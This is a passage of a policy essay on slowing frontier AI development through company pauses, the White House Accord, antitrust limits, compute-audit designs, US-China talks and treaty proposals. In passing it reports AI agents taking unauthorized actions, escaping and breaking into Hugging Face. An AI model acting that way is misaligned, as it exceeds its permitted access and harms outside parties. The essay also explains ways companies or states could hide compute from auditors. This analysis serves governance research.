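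### Pauses in training and research

After the attack, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to separate test systems from the internet and add monitoring. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold while smaller ones continued. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

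Anthropic had argued that it didn't need to pause while its safety measures were working. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that by September the company had acknowledged pausing some training to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. Both companies stopped to make specific repairs, which makes it easier to tell whether they used the time well.

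Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, favours this kind of pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. But a company under commercial pressure decides how much time is enough.

The measures Anthropic announced on 30 November cover more of its work. The company is delaying pretraining by at least six weeks, waiting 14 days before using new models for capabilities research, and pausing general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay.

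It is too early to know whether rivals will match these measures. The pause in releases is meant to end when Anthropic's filters are good enough, but Anthropic alone judges when they are.

### Whether the companies are giving up much

Critics have long suspected, as some did with GPT-2, that AI companies hold back models partly for publicity, because calling a product too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive. Epoch AI's findings on Mythos Preview support only part of that suspicion, since the jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws was real. Gyges is harsher about inspection, arguing that presenting METR as a meaningful check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

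Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that its example puts pressure on rivals. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. He concedes that this "race to the top", as he calls it, works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

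OpenAI's treatment of evaluators gives this theory some support. Altman promised employee-level access soon after Amodei did, so Amodei's example had an effect. But the promise was much easier to copy than the access, and OpenAI's evaluators got less than Altman had promised.

OpenAI says its safety measures came at "great cost". Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for its investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models. Holding back its largest training run may have cost far more.

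Small measures can still be worth taking. Anthropic's search of its old test records was easy compared with delaying a model, and it uncovered three break-ins. But so far the companies have decided for themselves when to stop, what to show and how long to wait. When OpenAI gave its evaluators less access than Altman had promised, nobody could make it give more.

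## Agreements to slow down, among companies and between governments

Each company that has slowed down so far has done so alone and on its own terms. People have been asking developers to slow down together since March 2023, when an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The letter asked for a pause that every key developer would join and outsiders could verify, and it asked governments to impose one if the companies couldn't arrange it quickly.

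No developer paused in response to the letter, and no government stepped in. A limit set at GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI while everyone else caught up, and Musk signed while he was setting up a competitor, xAI. Because the pause was supposed to include every key developer, each company could also reasonably wait for the others. Nobody had worked out who would check that developers had paused. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked technical detail, and said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 yet. Amodei's explanation, that nobody knew what to do with the extra time, may also be true, but he gave it three years later.

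### What developers asked for in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the next big letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. This was a much smaller request than the one in 2023, because the signatories wanted the ability to slow down but didn't say when to use it. People who wanted to slow down at once could therefore sign alongside people who thought it might never be necessary.

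Amodei went further in September with a three-step plan. Companies would first let in embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*), and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also agreed within a day. Agreeing was easy, since the plan didn't yet set a limit that anyone would have to obey.

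In November Amodei outlined a law that would contain some limits. It has five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test the models.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days, would keep companies from using significantly more capable models to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen it.
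- The government would pace the frontier by blocking models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Lifland fully supports the first three principles and thinks the waiting period should be longer. The two men disagree about the last principle mostly because they disagree about whether anyone can yet judge that a model is safe.

### The White House Accord

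The US government's main response so far is voluntary. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
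- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duties, but it leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

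The second and fourth layers are meant to prevent failures like the one at OpenAI in May, when a warning about misbehaving agents did not reach the people who needed it. But the Accord puts no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. If Sacks's view prevails, the Accord could delay the law that Amodei wants, because officials can point to it when someone says nothing has been done.

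### Why companies can't simply agree among themselves

American competition law is one obstacle to agreements among companies. Rivals who agree to limit what they sell are usually breaking the law, even if their motives are good. Six companies could probably legally write a common test for dangerous biological knowledge, but agreeing not to release any new models until March would make them look much more like a cartel.

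Safety is not a reliable defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court rejected a defence that assumed competition itself was harmful. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case may prevent officials from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

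Most of the Chamber's experts nevertheless opposed a special exemption for AI companies. They thought existing law could handle genuine cooperation on safety, and many wanted the authorities to give guidance, such as by reviewing proposed agreements before companies signed them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

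The antitrust risk therefore lies in private agreements between companies about pace. A company that slows down by itself isn't agreeing with anyone, and Congress could require every company to slow down. The public has some reason to be glad that private agreements are legally risky, because they could also protect the leading companies from competition. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the race its chief executive wants to slow.

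Companies would still mistrust each other even if the law changed. A company could publicly postpone a large training run and quietly give the spare chips to its researchers, and its rivals would have no way to find out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, pacing may last only if each firm can quickly see when the other speeds up.

The third obstacle is that the deal would not cover some rivals. None of the Accord's signatories is Chinese, and a limit that binds only those in the lead gives everyone else time to catch up.

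### How an auditor could check what the chips are doing

Most schemes for pacing AI development depend on knowing how companies use their computing power. The AI Futures Project has proposed "verified compute allocation disclosures", in which a company regularly reports what its chips were used for and an outsider checks the report.

In Larsen and Dean's version, the company begins by logging every job. For a research job, it records the owner, which chips the job used and when, its code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For a customer's request, it records the account, the model and the amount of text. It also keeps the transcript unless it has promised the customer not to.

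The company then converts the hours on its different chips into a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 hours. People and AI models sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The boundary is blurry, so *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) favors counting some harmless work as capabilities research over missing work that speeds AI up. It also suggests ignoring jobs that use very little compute. Counting everything a company does would be simpler, but it would leave no room to shift compute to safety research or to customers.

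The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 projects drawn at random from the work it classified as harmless, with larger projects more likely to be drawn. If a tenth of the compute in that category was really going to capabilities research, 30 draws would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If the share was only 2%, the chance would be 45% for one report but 97% over six reports, or about three months. Readers would still have to recognise the project from its description, and the sample could not include jobs missing from the log.

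Such hidden jobs are the harder part of the audit. Lifland divides the audit into checking that the chips an auditor can see did what the company claims, and checking that there are no other chips. A company might rent chips through another firm. It might also get around a waiting period by having a model it sells to the public do research outside the company, then bringing the results back in. So a waiting period needs these records nearly as much as a cap on compute does.

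Larsen and Dean admit that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company limited to 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%. That would be two-fifths more than the rules allow, but about a third of the 64% in their example of a company without a cap. Leicht is more sceptical and thinks limits on inputs are fairly easy to game.

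The disclosures would first go into the safety framework that California already requires companies to publish, and later into financial filings, where a false statement is more dangerous for the person who signs it. A company could start logging its jobs now, without waiting for a law or for its rivals.

Checking compliance is harder between governments because neither side would let the other's inspectors read its code. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that reaching an agreement may depend on whether states can tell who is complying. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as a promising target for verification because it is measurable and only a few companies have large amounts of it.

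Researchers are trying to design checks that would reveal little beyond what they are meant to verify. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is a working draft of a design for equipment that rival states could add to existing data centres. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the example of a country that wants to prove certain chips are only running finished models, not training new ones. That distinction is less useful than it used to be, because a model's attempts at practice tasks during reinforcement learning can look like ordinary use to an inspector. A country could run the practice at an inspected site and send the results to a hidden site for training.

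### What the United States and China have agreed

In September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua, China's official news agency, announced both in *Urgent* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

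*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's State Council calling them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead, so the American name doesn't mean the talks are about AI that far exceeds the best humans.

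The incident channel does not limit what either country builds, but it could still be valuable. If escaped American agents broke into a Chinese bank the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

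Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Voice of America found no mention of it in the written statements released after the talks. In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers far more decisions, but it is so vague that either country could claim to comply while letting a tired officer approve hundreds of targets an hour.

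Neither meeting produced a limit on training, research compute or the pace of AI. Amodei has described a range of possible agreements with China. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Getting both countries to test models before release would be harder, and setting a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. The leaders' agreement in Shenzhen is near the easy end of this range.

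Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Amodei wants to keep such controls while the two countries negotiate. The controls slow Chinese developers, which gives American developers more time to be careful, but they may also make China less willing to let inspectors count its chips. Western countries kept a technology embargo on the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still signed missile treaties with it, so export controls need not prevent an agreement. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspections.

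### Three designs for restraint between states

Some researchers have drafted arrangements that go much further. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in summer 2026, describes an international effort to pace AI development as part of a wider package of policies. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty that the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence that needs no treaty.

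| Design | What it limits | How states would check | What happens if a state cheats or refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | The pace at which frontier AI becomes more capable | Audited records of compute; tests of capability | If China refuses a deal, the US goes as slowly as it can without losing and tries to slow China |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The size of training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Tracking chips, gathering them in monitored sites and inspecting their use | Sanctions, and in extreme cases sabotage or force |
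| Deterrence | Any state's bid to dominate through AI | Mostly spying | Rivals sabotage the project, by hacking or if necessary by attacking data centres |

Lifland and colleagues think the compute shares and waiting periods they proposed for American companies could also work between countries. Eventually, governments could cap risk, as estimated by outside assessors. Their example is a cap of 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed at that cap would run an 11% risk over a year and 45% over five years, so a slowdown lasting many years would need a much lower cap.

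MIRI proposes the strictest limits. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders think GPT-4 needed. Existing models could stay in use. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep them where inspectors could monitor them.

A limit on training operations weakens as methods improve. If researchers cut the compute needed by two-thirds every year, a legal training run could produce a model better than GPT-4 within three years. MIRI would therefore also ban research into such improvements. That makes the treaty much more intrusive, because a government would have to watch researchers to know what they were working on, rather than only count chips in a warehouse.

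Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think deterrence requires very little trust. A state that fears a rival's superintelligence can already attack the data centres where the rival is building it, so each state has a reason not to race for dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want states to make this deterrence more stable, for example by building data centres far from cities.

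The weakness is that nobody knows when to attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but even METR's staff inside Anthropic couldn't say precisely how much AI was speeding up the research. Foreign spies would know less, so their governments might miss the danger or attack an ordinary training run. Players in the Intelligence Rising games did attack those leading in AI, so the threat is believable, but it is frightening to depend on. Under MIRI's treaty or Plan A, states would at least have inspectors' reports to argue about before anyone considered force.

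### Whether the American lead is long enough

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want to slow AI development and agree on many of the methods, but they disagree about how much the United States can achieve without China.

Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects enormous benefits from it, and he thinks it can be made safe. He argues that pacing development would let companies do the necessary work without giving up the American lead. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He thinks it should resume only if China seems determined to race regardless, and then go as slowly as it can without losing the race.

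If the United States slows down and China does not, the time the United States can gain before China catches up equals its lead, however sharply it slows. Suppose, for illustration, that it is nine months ahead and halves its pace. China catches up after 18 months, during which American developers do nine months' worth of work, so the slowdown gains nine months. If the United States stopped completely, China would catch up in nine months, and the gain would again be nine months.

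Amodei estimates that the lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, so even the extra year or two he hopes for would probably use it up unless China slowed down too.

China might slow down even without an agreement. According to Lifland and colleagues, Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American methods, so slower American progress would give them less to copy. If China's pace fell by a quarter when the American pace halved, China would need 36 months to catch up instead of 18, and the slowdown would gain 18 months. Tighter export controls and better security against theft could have a similar effect. What Amodei hopes for could therefore happen without a treaty, but only if Chinese developers rely heavily on American models, methods or chips, and nobody has a good measure of how much they do.

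None of this would gain the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary, and probably only a deal with China could. Even if Amodei is right that much less time would be enough, a deal with China would make pacing safer and could make it last longer. Neither Lifland nor Amodei has much evidence about how long the safety work will take.

Lifland's plan also has a timing problem, because a complete American pause could last only about as long as America's lead, and arms treaties often take longer than that to negotiate. The first agreement limiting American and Soviet strategic missiles took two and a half years. But in 1963, negotiators finished the treaty banning most nuclear tests in less than two weeks, after years of talks had settled what each side could accept. If the United States and China worked out terms for inspections before anyone paused, they would have a much better chance of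 finishing a treaty in time.

### People who oppose slowing down

*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, dissented in September while most other industry leaders were endorsing the idea of a slowdown. Parekh agrees with Huang. A slowdown might reduce Nvidia's chip sales, but Huang and Amodei both have an interest in the matter, and that doesn't make either of them wrong. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. That is a fair worry about rules that only large companies can afford to follow. It applies much less to a cap on research compute at a few frontier developers, which would restrict Anthropic but not smaller companies.

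A more fundamental objection is that there is no emergency. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions take a long time to adapt. They preferred to make society more resilient and warned that trying to restrict who can build AI would concentrate power. The acceleration METR found inside Anthropic is a reason not to be complacent about research, but it is weak evidence of how quickly hospitals or armies will use the results. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much weaker if the main danger is losing control of a model inside the company that made it, because that could happen before anyone else had adopted it.

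The American public mostly disagrees with the opponents. In an Associated Press-NORC poll quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought too slowly. The poll didn't measure what they would give up to slow it down.

Leicht argues that even people who want rapid progress should help design a good way to slow AI down, because frightened politicians will otherwise choose a crude one, such as shutting down a laboratory. This is plausible, since Parekh writes that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Some opponents of a slowdown may also be closer to supporting one than they sound. Sacks doubts that AI will improve itself explosively and, on Leicht's account, would like companies to spend more of their compute on products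 and less on research into self-improvement. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might do the same. Larsen and Dean want to move compute in the same direction to slow AI down.
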